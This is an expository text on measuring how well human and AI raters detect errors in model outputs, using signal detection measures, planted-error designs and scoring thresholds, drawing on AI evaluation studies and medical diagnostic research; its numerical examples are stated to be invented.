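A checker who wrongly flags a small share of true claims can mislabel a large share of sound answers. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims, independently of one another. In an answer with 20 claims, all true, the chance that the checker flags none of them is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%. If one flagged claim is enough to label an answer flawed, the checker will mislabel about 64% of sound answers of that length.

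Rechecking the labels helps, but rechecking only those that differ from the rater's verdicts inflates the rater's score, even if it saves time. It corrects every wrong label that counted against the rater and leaves those that counted in the rater's favour. If 10% of the labels were swapped in each of two equal groups, a rater with a true d′ of 2.12 would score about 2.25 after this check. A random sample, relabelled by someone who has not seen the rater's verdicts, avoids this bias and gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

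## Building test outputs with planted errors

An experimenter who plants an error knows exactly what it is and where it is, without having to search for it. The usual procedure is to take an output that careful checking has found to be sound, change one thing to make it wrong, and show the original to some raters and the altered version to others. The original then counts as sound and the altered version as flawed.

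Even with planted errors, someone has to decide how serious an error must be for an output to count as flawed. If the altered version gets a canal's length wrong by one kilometre, a rater may notice and reasonably approve it anyway. Planting errors avoids disputes about labels only if the errors are serious enough that any sensible rule would count the altered version as flawed.

### Making a matched pair

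The first step is to check the original more thoroughly than usual, using several sources for a factual answer, extra tests for a program and a line-by-line reading for an argument. The experimenter can discard any original that remains doubtful. Someone labelling a model's natural outputs has less freedom to do this, because dropping the doubtful ones would leave an unusually easy sample.

Next, the experimenter chooses the type, place and severity of each error, preferably before seeing any verdicts, and varies all three. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) tested whether language models notice corrupted documents, but 37 of its 60 nonsense insertions used the same phrase, "dolphin choir". A reader who has noticed the phrase once will almost certainly notice it again, so those 37 insertions provide much less evidence than 37 different errors would.

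A planted error may contradict the rest of the text, which lets raters detect it without knowing the subject. Suppose an answer about the Suez Canal says that digging began in 1859, took ten years and ended with the opening in 1869. If the experimenter changes only the opening date to 1859, a rater who knows nothing about the canal can see the contradiction. Moving the start of digging to 1849 would remove the contradiction but add a second false claim. Deleting the start date and duration from both the correct and altered versions is simpler.

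Some experimenters deliberately leave a contradiction between the planted error and the rest of the document. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), one planted error changed a "2.25× speed-up" to "2.5×" in one part of a manuscript but left the correct figure in the results, which tests careful reading. In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026), AI agents wrote code from specifications containing planted mistakes. The experimenters also edited any explanatory text that named the affected quantity, so an agent had to notice a conflict with physics or with the wider specification.

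In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested an automated checker of answers that a language model had drawn from databases. After planting an error in a query, they ran it and had the model rewrite its answer from the results, so that the text matched the wrong figures. Rewriting can change an answer's style as well as its content, so ideally the version without the error should be rewritten the same way.

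The experimenter then compares the two versions word by word and confirms that the altered one is wrong. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, assembled 120 pairs of hardware designs, each with a correct version and a supposedly faulty one, and had 12 language models review them. Six of the "faulty" designs in fact worked, and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulation software. These six accounted for 59 of the 118 faults that the models apparently missed.

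Editing may also leave superficial traces in the altered version. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to explain each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers then trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small classifiers struggled, which suggests that the edits left no obvious traces.

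Finally, each rater should see only one version of each output. In Mahmud's study, most models were better at identifying the correct design when they saw both versions together than when they judged each one alone. One group of raters can see the sound versions of the odd-numbered outputs and the altered versions of the even-numbered ones, while a second group sees the reverse. Both groups then judge the same topics, so a difficult topic affects both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

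### Several hit rates and one false-alarm rate

The same design can compare several kinds of error. Suppose an experimenter has 60 sound answers and makes three altered versions of each, one with a reversed conclusion, one with a wrong figure and one with an invented quotation. For each answer, three of six raters see the sound version and the other three each see a different altered version. By rotating the versions, the experimenter can give every rater 30 sound answers and 10 with each kind of error. The invented results below pool the six raters.

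| Version | Rejected | Rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 18 of 180 | F = 0.10 | |
| Reversed conclusion | 48 of 60 | H = 0.80 | 2.12 |
| Wrong figure | 30 of 60 | H = 0.50 | 1.28 |
| Invented quotation | 18 of 60 | H = 0.30 | 0.76 |

All three hit rates use the same false-alarm rate, because a sound answer contains none of the three errors and the raters don't know which kind to expect. F therefore cancels out when the experimenter compares two kinds of error, A and B:

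d′(A) − d′(B) = z(H for A) − z(H for B)

The criterion, c, cannot be compared across kinds of error. Calculated separately for each kind, it would be 0.22, 0.64 and 0.90, but only because the midpoint between the curves moves while the raters' cut-off stays the same.

Combining the three kinds of error gives a hit rate of 96/180, or 0.53, and a d′ of 1.37. Both figures depend on which errors the experimenter planted as well as on the raters. The same raters would have scored higher if more of the errors had been reversed conclusions.

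A test needs the sound versions of the answers even when the hit rate is high. Venkat and Anjali planted a wrong aggregate (a mistake in how a query combines its data) in a set of answers. Their checker withheld 75% of the altered answers, but it had already withheld 38% of the same answers before the alteration. If withholding an answer counts as rejecting it, d′ is only 0.97.

An experiment can collect thousands of verdicts on only a few outputs, but repeated verdicts on the same error are less informative than verdicts on different errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* accounts for this by grouping its results by error, which gives 145 groups.

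### Displayed reasoning and AI overseers

The restaurant study by Chen and colleagues, in which the overseers were language models rather than people, used matched pairs of answers to 19 requests. Each request had several requirements. The sound version recommended a restaurant that met them all, and the altered version recommended one that met all but one. For example, when a user wanted a cheap French restaurant in Nashville, the altered version recommended one that was too expensive.

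The overseers always saw customer reviews, including one that revealed the failure. The researchers varied the displayed account of the system's checks, or "procedural trace", across four levels: no account, a four-step summary, a check of each requirement in turn, and the same check with an added claim to have re-examined one requirement, which in the altered versions was the one the restaurant failed. They also varied whether each review was labelled with its restaurant's name. Combining five models, 19 requests, two versions, four traces, two labelling conditions and three repetitions gave 4,560 judgements, of which 4,551 were usable.

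In the pooled results, false alarms rose while sensitivity changed little, but the models differed widely. Without labels on the reviews, the false-alarm rate of Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 58% with no trace to 96% with the trace that claimed an extra check, while the rates of two Claude Opus models rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Labels lowered Qwen's rate, but it still rose from 25% to 65%. The recommendations and reviews were the same at every level, so harder cases cannot explain the increase.

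The experiment is much less informative about missed errors. The overseers caught nearly every planted error, so there was almost no room for one kind of trace to help more than another. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the results also can't show whether a persuasive trace would hide a subtler error. A pilot test could have identified errors that overseers catch perhaps half the time. The results also don't establish how human raters would respond to the same traces.

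### Response length and human raters

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 participants to judge 15 answers that GPT-5 had written to critical-thinking questions. Eight answers were correct, and seven had an error planted in the final yes-or-no conclusion, with the reasoning before it left intact. The researchers grouped the answers, which ranged from 42 to 150 words, into short, medium and long.

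They reported the estimated probability of a correct verdict for each length. This probability is H for an incorrect answer and 1 − F for a correct one, so their results also give approximate values of d′ and c.

| Length of answer | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.245 | 0.285 | −0.12 | 0.63 |
| Medium | 0.542 | 0.189 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| Long | 0.307 | 0.205 | 0.32 | 0.66 |

Participants leaned towards approving answers of every length. They could not tell right from wrong at all when answers were short. They did considerably better with medium-length answers, mostly through higher sensitivity rather than a greater readiness to reject.

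This is weak evidence that medium-length answers help people find errors. Each question had only one answer, either correct or incorrect, at one length, so the answers were not matched pairs. With seven incorrect answers spread over three lengths, at least one length had no more than two, and one unusually obvious mistake could produce much of the difference. The 95% confidence intervals for the hit rates were also wide, at 13% to 42% for short answers and 36% to 71% for medium ones.

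The result is also limited because every error was in the conclusion. Some participants noticed that the reasoning seemed fine but the conclusion contradicted it. With other errors, such as false premises that lead smoothly to a false conclusion, a different answer length might work best. A stronger experiment would include a sound and an altered version of each answer at 50, 100 and 150 words, and divide the six versions among different raters.

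### Manuscripts full of errors

Medical researchers used planted errors to test scientific reviewers long before people had to check the output of language models. For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) wrote a fictitious paper about treating migraine with the drug propranolol and planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. They sent it to the 262 reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Of the 203 who returned a review, 199 recommended what the journal should do with the paper.

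| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17.3% | 11.8% |
| Revise | 67 | 29.6% | 22.0% |
| Reject | 117 | 39.1% | 25.2% |

Reviewers can have a high hit rate for whole papers and still miss most of the major errors in them. The hit rate here is 59% if only a recommendation to reject counts as a hit, and 92% if a request for revision also counts. Yet on average these reviewers found only about 34% of the major errors, and 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the paper's conclusions.

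The reviewers who recommended acceptance still found an average of 1.7 major errors each. Signal detection analysis would therefore count some approvals as misses even though the reviewer had seen an error that the researchers considered serious.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger experiment with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The reviewers received three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors, and some were trained between papers. On average, they found 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and the training made little difference. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported that its randomisation, the method of assigning patients to treatments, was biased, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it.

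Neither experiment provides a false-alarm rate, because no reviewer received a sound version. A reviewer who rejects nearly every paper would do well on the verdicts. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of peer review, Schroter and colleagues' papers had been accepted for publication before the researchers planted errors in them. The researchers could have measured false alarms by sending the originals to a random half of the reviewers, although accepted papers aren't always sound.

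### Are planted errors easier to find than natural ones?

Planted errors can be easier or harder to find than the errors a model makes on its own. McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs their contractors inserted were more severe and harder for people to catch than a set of natural bugs. They had asked the contractors to make sure that an AI critic missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts, whereas a person had already caught every natural bug in the set. The comparison leaves out natural bugs that nobody noticed, so it does not show that planted bugs are harder to catch in general.

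Mahmud's study includes a better comparison. For each of 42 hardware designs, it had one correct version, one with a natural fault, written by a language model, and one with a planted fault, made by changing a single operator or value. Twelve AI reviewers together missed 28 of 504 natural faults but only 9 of 504 planted ones. They rejected about the same share of the correct designs in both tests, 22% and 21%. Pooling the reviewers gives a d′ of about 2.37 for natural faults and 2.91 for planted ones. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator is easy to see, whereas a model's own mistake is surrounded by code that looks right.

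The gap was far larger for Venkat and Anjali's checker. It withheld 89% of the answers with planted errors and 37% of their unaltered versions, for a d′ of 1.54. Among the model's natural answers, it withheld 44% of the wrong ones and 36% of the correct ones, for a d′ of 0.21. The test with planted errors therefore greatly overstated the checker's ability to detect natural errors, which was close to none.

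This is partly because the researchers chose kinds of error that the checker was designed to catch. They also planted the errors in answers that had been correct, so the model could handle the underlying questions. Natural errors are more likely on difficult questions, where a checker may struggle too. Mahmud's comparison avoids this second problem because the planted and natural faults occur in the same designs.

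The most direct check on planted errors is to include some independently labelled natural errors and compare how often raters catch each kind on similar tasks. Researchers can also measure how closely the two sets of errors match. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers took 100 multiplication attempts in which a model had made a mistake, cut each one off just before the first wrong step, and generated 10,000 artificial errors at that point. These included the model's actual mistake in nearly every case.

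Exact matches are unlikely in long answers, but an analyst can sort the natural errors into kinds and weight the hit rates accordingly. Suppose 10% of a model's natural errors are reversed conclusions, 30% are wrong figures and 60% are invented quotations. For the six raters in the earlier example, the expected hit rate is

0.1 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.41

With F still at 0.10, d′ falls from 1.37 to 1.05. This adjustment corrects for the mix of errors but still assumes that a planted wrong figure is as hard to notice as a natural one.

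Removing easy errors does not necessarily make a test more realistic. *FLAWS* (2025) describes an automated procedure for planting errors that invalidate a scientific paper's claims. Several rounds of filtering out invalid and easy errors left 39% of those proposed by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7% of those proposed by GPT-5. Raters' hit rates on the remaining errors would partly reflect how strict the filter was. A filter that relies on a model may also keep errors that people find obvious.

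### From one planted error to several

A hit rate for outputs with one error does not directly give the hit rate for outputs with four. As a starting point, suppose that each error has the same chance of prompting a rejection, independently of the others. Let q be the chance that one error fails to do so. A rater approves an output with n errors only if nothing else prompts a rejection and none of the n errors does, so

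1 − H(n) = (1 − F) × qⁿ

For the wrong figures in the earlier example, F is 0.10 and H is 0.50 with one error, so q is 0.50/0.90, or 0.56. The formula predicts a hit rate of 0.72 with two errors and 0.91 with four. The rate rises because the rater has more chances to notice an error, even though the rater is no better at noticing any particular one.

Real hit rates may rise more slowly than the formula predicts. If half the raters catch every wrong figure and the other half catch none, adding more wrong figures will barely raise the hit rate. Baxt and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers differ in this way, since those who rejected the paper found more than twice the share of major errors found by those who accepted it. Hit rates could also rise faster than predicted if one suspicious statement makes a rater check the rest more carefully.

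An experimenter can find out by giving different raters versions of the same outputs with one, two and four errors. If the hit rates differ clearly from 0.72 and 0.91, results from single errors will need adjusting before anyone applies them to long outputs with many mistakes.

### Errors that were already there

The supposedly sound version may contain an error that nobody noticed. McAleese and colleagues ran an AI critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again alongside the criticism. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without criticisms, a second person gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic's comments may have swayed some contractors, but one person's approval is not enough to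 show that an answer is sound.

A hidden error affects both members of a matched pair. The "sound" version really has one error and the altered version has two. Suppose 10% of the originals contain a hidden error that is as noticeable as the planted wrong figure. Using the hit rates of 0.50 for one error and 0.72 for two, the analyst observes

F = 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.14

H = 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.52

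The raters' d′ appears to be 1.14 instead of 1.28. This distortion is smaller than swapped labels would cause, because the altered versions are still flawed and their labels remain correct.

If almost every rater rejects a supposedly sound output, it is worth checking for hidden errors. Only one design in Mahmud's study was misjudged by all 12 reviewers, because the supposedly correct design did not match the specification. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, nearly half of the false alarms on recommendations with labelled reviews cited evidence against the recommended restaurant. The researchers regard these rejections as mistaken, but such cases should be rechecked.

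The best time for that second look is after a pilot with separate raters, because discarding suspicious originals after the main experiment would inflate scores, just as selective relabelling does. If the experimenter finds a hidden error only after the main experiment, they can report the results with and without the affected pair.

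## Setting one threshold for the whole response

With a response-level threshold, the analyst might count a response as flawed if it contains any error, only if it contains a serious one, or only if most of it is wrong. This choice can make the same rater look lenient or strict.

Suppose a rater approves or rejects 200 answers to medical questions, and each answer makes ten claims. An expert has labelled every claim as correct or incorrect and classed each error as minor, such as the wrong year for a drug's approval, or major, such as the wrong dose.

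| Errors in the output | Outputs | Rejected | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| One minor error | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| One major error | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Six wrong claims, some of them major | 20 | 18 | 90% |

The rater rejects 65 outputs in all, and rejects worse outputs more often.

### The same 65 rejections under three rules

If any error makes an output flawed, 120 outputs are flawed (60 + 40 + 20), and the rater rejects 57 of them (15 + 24 + 18). The other 80 are sound, and the rater rejects 8 of them.

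H = 57/120 = 0.475, F = 8/80 = 0.100

d′ = z(0.475) − z(0.100) = −0.06 + 1.28 = 1.22

c = −½(−0.06 − 1.28) = 0.67

If only major errors count, the 60 outputs with one minor error are classed as sound, and the 15 rejections among them change from hits to false alarms.

H = 42/60 = 0.700, F = 23/140 = 0.164

d′ = 0.52 + 0.98 = 1.50

c = −½(0.52 − 0.98) = 0.23

If an output is flawed only when most of its claims are wrong, the 40 outputs with one major error become sound too.

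H = 18/20 = 0.900, F = 47/180 = 0.261

d′ = 1.28 + 0.64 = 1.92

c = −½(1.28 − 0.64) = −0.32

A manager using the any-error rule would conclude that this rater is too lenient and should be stricter. If the manager applied the mostly-wrong rule to the same ratings, they would conclude that the rater rejects too much.

The d′ of 1.92 measures how well the rater distinguishes mostly wrong answers from all others, including 40 with an error as serious as a wrong dose. The d′ of 1.22 measures how well the rater distinguishes perfect answers from all others, including 60 with only a minor fault. Because these are different distinctions, a higher d′ is no reason to prefer a rule. Accuracy does not settle the choice either. It ranks the rules differently from d′, at 64.5% under the any-error rule, 79.5% under the major-error rule and 75.5% under the mostly-wrong rule.

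### Why c falls when the rule becomes more lenient

The hit rate H is the percentage of outputs in the flawed pile that the rater rejects, and the false-alarm rate F is the percentage rejected in the sound pile. The rater rejects 25% of the outputs with one minor error. Moving these outputs from the flawed pile to the sound pile raises H, because 25% is below the flawed pile's rejection rate of 47.5%. It also raises F, because 25% is above the sound pile's rejection rate of 10%.

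The same thing happens whenever the rejection rate of the group that moves lies between F and H. Both rates rise, so z(H) and z(F) rise too, and c, which is minus half their sum, falls. The rater seems stricter because the outputs that moved from the flawed pile to the sound pile are rejected less often than the rest of the flawed pile but more often than the rest of the sound pile.

Sensitivity can rise or fall, because d′ is z(H) minus z(F) and depends on which of them rises more. In the example, moving the minor-error group raises z(H) by 0.59 and z(F) by only 0.30, so d′ rises. If the rater had rejected 27 of these 60 outputs instead of 15, the same move would lower d′ from 1.47 to 1.20, while c would still fall, from 0.55 to 0.08. With 21 rejections, d′ would be 1.34 under both rules.

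Occasionally, the group's rejection rate lies outside this range. For example, raters may reject rude answers more often than answers with false claims. Moving the rude answers from the flawed pile to the sound one would then lower H and raise F, so d′ would fall, while c could rise or fall.

Signal detection theory shows the same effect. Suppose that each of the four groups has a normal curve of the same width, and that the curve for outputs without errors peaks at 0. The rejection rates then put the rater's cut-off at 1.28 and the other three peaks at 0.61, 1.53 and 2.56. Changing the rule regroups the curves, which moves the midpoint between the two piles, but the cut-off and the peaks stay where they are.

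Combining curves also breaks the assumption that both piles have normal curves of equal width, so d′ changes when the rater's cut-off moves. If this rater became stricter and lowered the cut-off from 1.28 to 0.5, d′ under the any-error rule would drop from 1.22 to 1.08, even though the four curves had not moved. An analyst could mistake this for a small loss of sensitivity.

### Moving the threshold in medical tests

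Medical researchers face the same choice when they compare a yes-or-no test with a graded measure of disease. (They call H "sensitivity" and 1 − F "specificity", so "sensitivity" in their papers does not mean d′.)

*Diagnostic accuracy of multi-parametric MRI and TRUS biopsy in prostate cancer (PROMIS)* (Ahmed, El-Shater Bosaily and colleagues, 2017) compared prostate scans of 576 men with biopsies that took samples every 5 mm. Radiologists had judged 418 of the scans suspicious. The researchers scored the radiologists' readings against three definitions of "clinically significant" cancer, based on how aggressive the cells looked and how much of a sample they filled.

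Under the broadest definition, 331 men had significant cancer, H was 0.87 and F was 0.53. Under the narrowest, 230 men had it, H was 0.93 and F was 0.59. Narrowing the definition therefore raises d′ from about 1.05 to 1.2 and lowers c from about −0.60 to −0.85, although the scans and the radiologists' readings are the same. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the definition made no marked difference to performance. That is fair for H and F, which each changed by about six percentage points. The shift was fairly small partly because only 101 men, about 18% of the total, were reclassified, compared with 30% of the outputs in the invented example.

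In a study of sleep apnoea, d′ fell and then rose again as the threshold increased. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Application value of joint STOP-Bang questionnaire and Epworth Sleepiness Scale*, gave 1,671 patients the short STOP-Bang questionnaire and then recorded how often their breathing stopped or became shallow overnight. A questionnaire score of at least three counted as positive. The last two columns are calculated from the rates the researchers report.

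| Events per hour that count as apnoea | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.788 | 0.526 | 0.73 | −0.43 |
| 15 or more | 0.812 | 0.619 | 0.58 | −0.59 |
| 30 or more | 0.857 | 0.652 | 0.68 | −0.73 |

The questionnaire flagged about 74% of the patients with mild apnoea (5 to 15 events), which was close to the hit rate (H) of 79% but far above the false-alarm rate (F) of 53%. Counting these patients as healthy therefore raised F much more than H, and d′ fell. The questionnaire also flagged about 74% of the patients with moderate apnoea (15 to 30 events), but F had already risen to 62%, so counting them as healthy too raised F less, and d′ recovered somewhat.

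The non-normal shape of the combined piles does not explain this pattern. Zheng and colleagues also calculated the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with apnoea scores higher on the questionnaire than a randomly chosen patient without it. This measure uses all the scores and does not assume normal curves. It followed the same pattern, falling from 0.724 to 0.703 and then partly recovering to 0.712. *Use and Performance of the STOP-Bang Questionnaire for Obstructive Sleep Apnea Screening* also reports a higher pooled false-alarm rate for sleep clinics at the threshold of 30 events (76%) than at 15 (72%).

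The choice of threshold can matter even if the graded measure is only one of several imperfect tests. *Meta-analysis of dichotomous and ordinal tests without a gold standard* (2021) estimated the accuracy of ultrasound by combining its results with those of a blood test and the Wells score, which grades a patient's risk as low, moderate or high. Ultrasound's estimated hit rate was 0.80 with one way of splitting the Wells score in two and 0.69 with the other. The uncertainty ranges overlap considerably, so this is weaker evidence than the other two studies provide. The paper recommends keeping all three grades in the statistical model.

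Another way to avoid choosing a threshold is to average over all of them. *Evaluating the diagnostic powers of variables and their linear combinations* (2011) proposes this for the AUC and allows some thresholds to count more than others. For plain yes-or-no verdicts, the AUC is (1 + H − F)/2. For the 200 outputs, it is 0.69 under the any-error rule, 0.77 under the major-error rule and 0.82 under the mostly-wrong rule, and the average is 0.76. *nonbinROC* (Nguyen, 2007) provides software for related measures that work with a graded reference standard.

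An average of this kind is useful for summarising how well a rater separates better outputs from worse ones. It cannot replace c, because judging whether a rater is too lenient requires first deciding which outputs the rater should reject.

### Thresholds that researchers use

Studies of factual errors in model outputs often use an any-error rule. In *RAGTruth*, a collection of model responses, annotators marked each passage that contained an invented or unsupported statement. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts a response in this collection as hallucinated if it contains at least one marked passage, so a response with one gets the same label as a response with ten. Under this rule, 943 of the 2,675 responses in the test set count as hallucinated.

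The any-error rule is simple and needs no judgement about severity, but it marks long answers wrong more often. If each claim has a 3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 26% of answers with 10 claims will contain an error, compared with 60% of answers with 30 claims. A rule based on the share of wrong claims avoids this, but it may pass an answer that contains a dangerous error if enough of the other claims are correct.

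Other studies look mainly at whether the answer to the question is right. The guidelines in *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) told annotators to mark a response as correct if it contained one of the reference answers. Annotators did not have to check additional claims unless these were so nonsensical that the whole response seemed wrong.

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) labelled 900 answers to similar questions under a stricter rule, in which a false detail counts against an answer even if the main answer is correct. They contrast this with the still stricter rule that some automatic labelling methods in effect apply, which counts any claim the reference answer does not support as a hallucination, even if the claim is true.

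Suppose the question is when the Suez Canal opened and the reference answer is "1869".

| Response | Main answer must be right | No false claims | No claims beyond the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1869" | Sound | Sound | Sound |
| "1869, after ten years of digging" | Sound | Sound | Flawed |
| "1869, after fifteen years of digging" | Sound | Flawed | Flawed |
| "1859" | Flawed | Flawed | Flawed |

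Valjakka and colleagues tested seven language models as judges, using prompts that defined a hallucination in different ways. For most combinations of judge and answering model, asking about false claims instead of unsupported ones brought the labels closer to those of human annotators. It also made the judges' mistakes less one-sided, because they rejected fewer correct answers for adding true details. An analyst who saw only the verdicts could have mistaken the effect of the prompt for the judges' own bias towards rejecting answers.

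The rule may also be a number with little obvious meaning. Valjakka and colleagues cite studies that score an answer by how many words it shares with the reference answer, in the same order. Some count the answer as correct if its score is above 0.3, others only if it is above 0.5.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared three thresholds on the same 660 summaries by ten language models. Annotators marked statements that went beyond the source text as "unwanted", "questionable" or "benign", meaning a true or reasonable addition that a reader might welcome. Each summary took the label of its worst statement.

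Among summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 49% were flawed if only unwanted statements counted, 62% if questionable ones also counted, and 84% if benign ones did too. For GPT-4o, the figures were 39%, 52% and 66%. The threshold also changed how some models ranked.

Annotators agreed fairly well when a summary was either fully consistent with its source or clearly bad, scoring 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. When "questionable" was a separate category, agreement was only 0.58. Researchers may be tempted to leave such disputed outputs out of the analysis.

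### Dropping the borderline outputs

Suppose an analyst cannot decide whether minor errors should count and drops the 60 outputs with only minor errors from the set of 200. The remaining flawed outputs all have major errors, and the remaining sound outputs have no errors.

H = 42/60 = 0.700, F = 8/80 = 0.100

d′ = 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.81

c = −½(0.52 − 1.28) = 0.38

This d′ is higher than it would be if the minor-error outputs counted as flawed (1.22) or as sound (1.50). This happens whenever the dropped group's rejection rate lies between those of the two remaining groups, because dropping the group raises H if it had counted as flawed and lowers F if it had counted as sound. Also dropping the 40 outputs with one major error would raise d′ to 2.56, although the rater's verdicts on the remaining outputs would not change.

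*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes this problem in medicine. People whose condition is close to the threshold for a diagnosis are the most likely to get a wrong test result, so a test looks more accurate in a study with few of them. For example, a pregnancy test would seem more accurate at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are in the earliest stages of pregnancy.

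Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated the effect for a disease that affects 20% of people. When many people were close to the threshold, H was 0.85 and F was 0.05, which corresponds to a d′ of 2.68. When few people were close to it, H was 0.98 and F was 0.01, which corresponds to a d′ of 4.38.

An experiment that plants only serious errors makes the same exclusion. This is reasonable for comparing raters or working conditions, but the resulting d′ will probably be higher than it would be for a natural set of outputs.

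Researchers can also exclude outputs for reasons unrelated to difficulty. *Decision Models as Judges* tests detection of one kind of factual error at a time and leaves out responses that contain only another kind, which would be hard to label as correct or incorrect. The result measures how well a judge detects that kind of error among otherwise error-free responses, rather than among everything a model might write.

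*FaithBench* has the opposite bias, because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. Those detectors had a balanced accuracy (the average of H and 1 − F) of at most 58%, little better than guessing. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a newer way of prompting language models to judge these summaries reached 84%, so the difficulty was partly due to the earlier methods. Neither figure applies to ordinary summaries, many of which are easier to classify.

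Letting raters answer "not sure" can also create exclusions. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) asked people whether their teammates were humans or AI systems, and reported "not sure" answers separately rather than counting them as either verdict. This avoids inventing an opinion for them. But if people choose "not sure" mainly in difficult cases, d′ calculated from the remaining answers will be too high.

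Forcing every borderline case into one of two categories can also distort the results. *Forcing dichotomous disease classification from reference standards leads to bias* (2019) simulated panels of experts who had to decide whether each patient had a disease, even when the evidence was uncertain. This biased the estimated accuracy of the test being evaluated, upward or downward depending on the circumstances. The paper suggests that experts could give a probability instead, but says that studies with real data are still needed to show whether this helps.

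The safest approach is to keep the borderline outputs and report the results twice, once counting them as correct and once as incorrect. An analyst who has a good reason to exclude them can also report the results without them, along with how many were excluded and how often raters rejected them. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* likewise tells readers to check whether a study left out people with ambiguous or intermediate results.

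It also matters when the analyst chose the threshold. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* asks researchers to justify the thresholds for both the test and the reference standard, and to state whether they set them before or after collecting the data. An analyst who tried all three rules on the 200 outputs and kept only the one with the highest d′ would report the mostly-wrong rule, even if a single wrong dose could seriously harm a patient.

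### When the rater and the analyst use different definitions

The calculations so far leave out the rater's own idea of a flawed output. Raters who apply a different rule from the analyst's can seem biased or insensitive even if they make no mistakes.

Suppose a second rater reads the same 200 outputs but is told to reject only those with major errors. This rater rejects all 60 outputs with major errors and none of the other 140. The any-error rule counts this as 60 hits out of 120 flawed outputs and no false alarms among the 80 sound ones. Because F is 0, the calculation needs the log-linear correction.

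H = 60.5/121 = 0.500, F = 0.5/81 = 0.006

d′ = 0 + 2.50 = 2.50

c = −½(0 − 2.50) = 1.25

By these figures, a rater who followed the instructions perfectly is extremely lenient and misses half of the flawed outputs. The table shows the same rater's results under each rule.

| Scoring rule | H (corrected) | F (corrected) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0.500 | 0.006 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Major errors only | 0.992 | 0.004 | 5.09 | 0.15 |
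| Mostly wrong | 0.976 | 0.224 | 2.74 | −0.61 |

Even under the matching rule, c is not exactly 0, because the correction has a larger effect on the smaller pile.

Raters may notice a fault but not think it counts as an error. *IndoNutriQA* (2026) asked three experts to rate answers to questions about clinical nutrition. Some answers repeated themselves or contained stray formatting code. The experts mentioned this in their notes but still gave these answers average scores of 4.4 out of 5 for factuality, 4.2 for completeness and 4.4 for safety. If an analyst had counted these faults as errors, the high scores would have made it look as if the experts had missed them.

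The definitions can differ even when both people find fault with an answer. In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study, a scientist and a model developer reviewed an answer about a microphone array. Both noted that important information was missing, but only the scientist also recorded an error in the order of events. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about which kinds of error were most important, so "reject the answer if it has a serious error" may mean something different to each expert.

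In the prostate trial, Ahmed and colleagues also assessed a standard biopsy, which took fewer samples than the thorough one used as the reference standard. Its result is a grade of cancer, so the definition of a positive result changed along with the reference standard, and the broader definition produced more positives. With the narrow definition, H was 0.48 and F was 0.04. With the broad one, H was 0.60 and F was 0.02. The criterion, c, was about 0.9 both times, whereas it changed by about 0.25 for the scans, whose readings stayed fixed. The standard biopsy's c is imprecise because there were very few false alarms, but the comparison illustrates why a change of scoring rule should come with a matching change in what raters are looking for.

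### Writing instructions that match the scoring rule

The instructions should tell raters which errors justify a rejection, and should use the same definitions that the people labeling the reference set use. For the major-error rule, they might read: "Reject the answer if it contains at least one error that could change what a patient does. Approve it if it contains only smaller errors, even if you notice several." A vaguer instruction, such as "Reject bad answers", would leave each rater to choose their own threshold.

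The instructions also need to cover problems such as clumsy style, missing information and claims that raters cannot verify, or raters will decide for themselves how to treat them. For example, in a test of whether people can recognise working code, the instructions should tell raters to ignore style, because some maintainers in METR's study rejected working patches over it.

Examples are most useful when they fall near the threshold. Almost everyone will reject an answer with six wrong claims, so raters learn little about the rule from it. They learn more from an answer that gives the right dose but the wrong year of approval, along with an explanation of why it should pass. The examples should not appear again in the main test.

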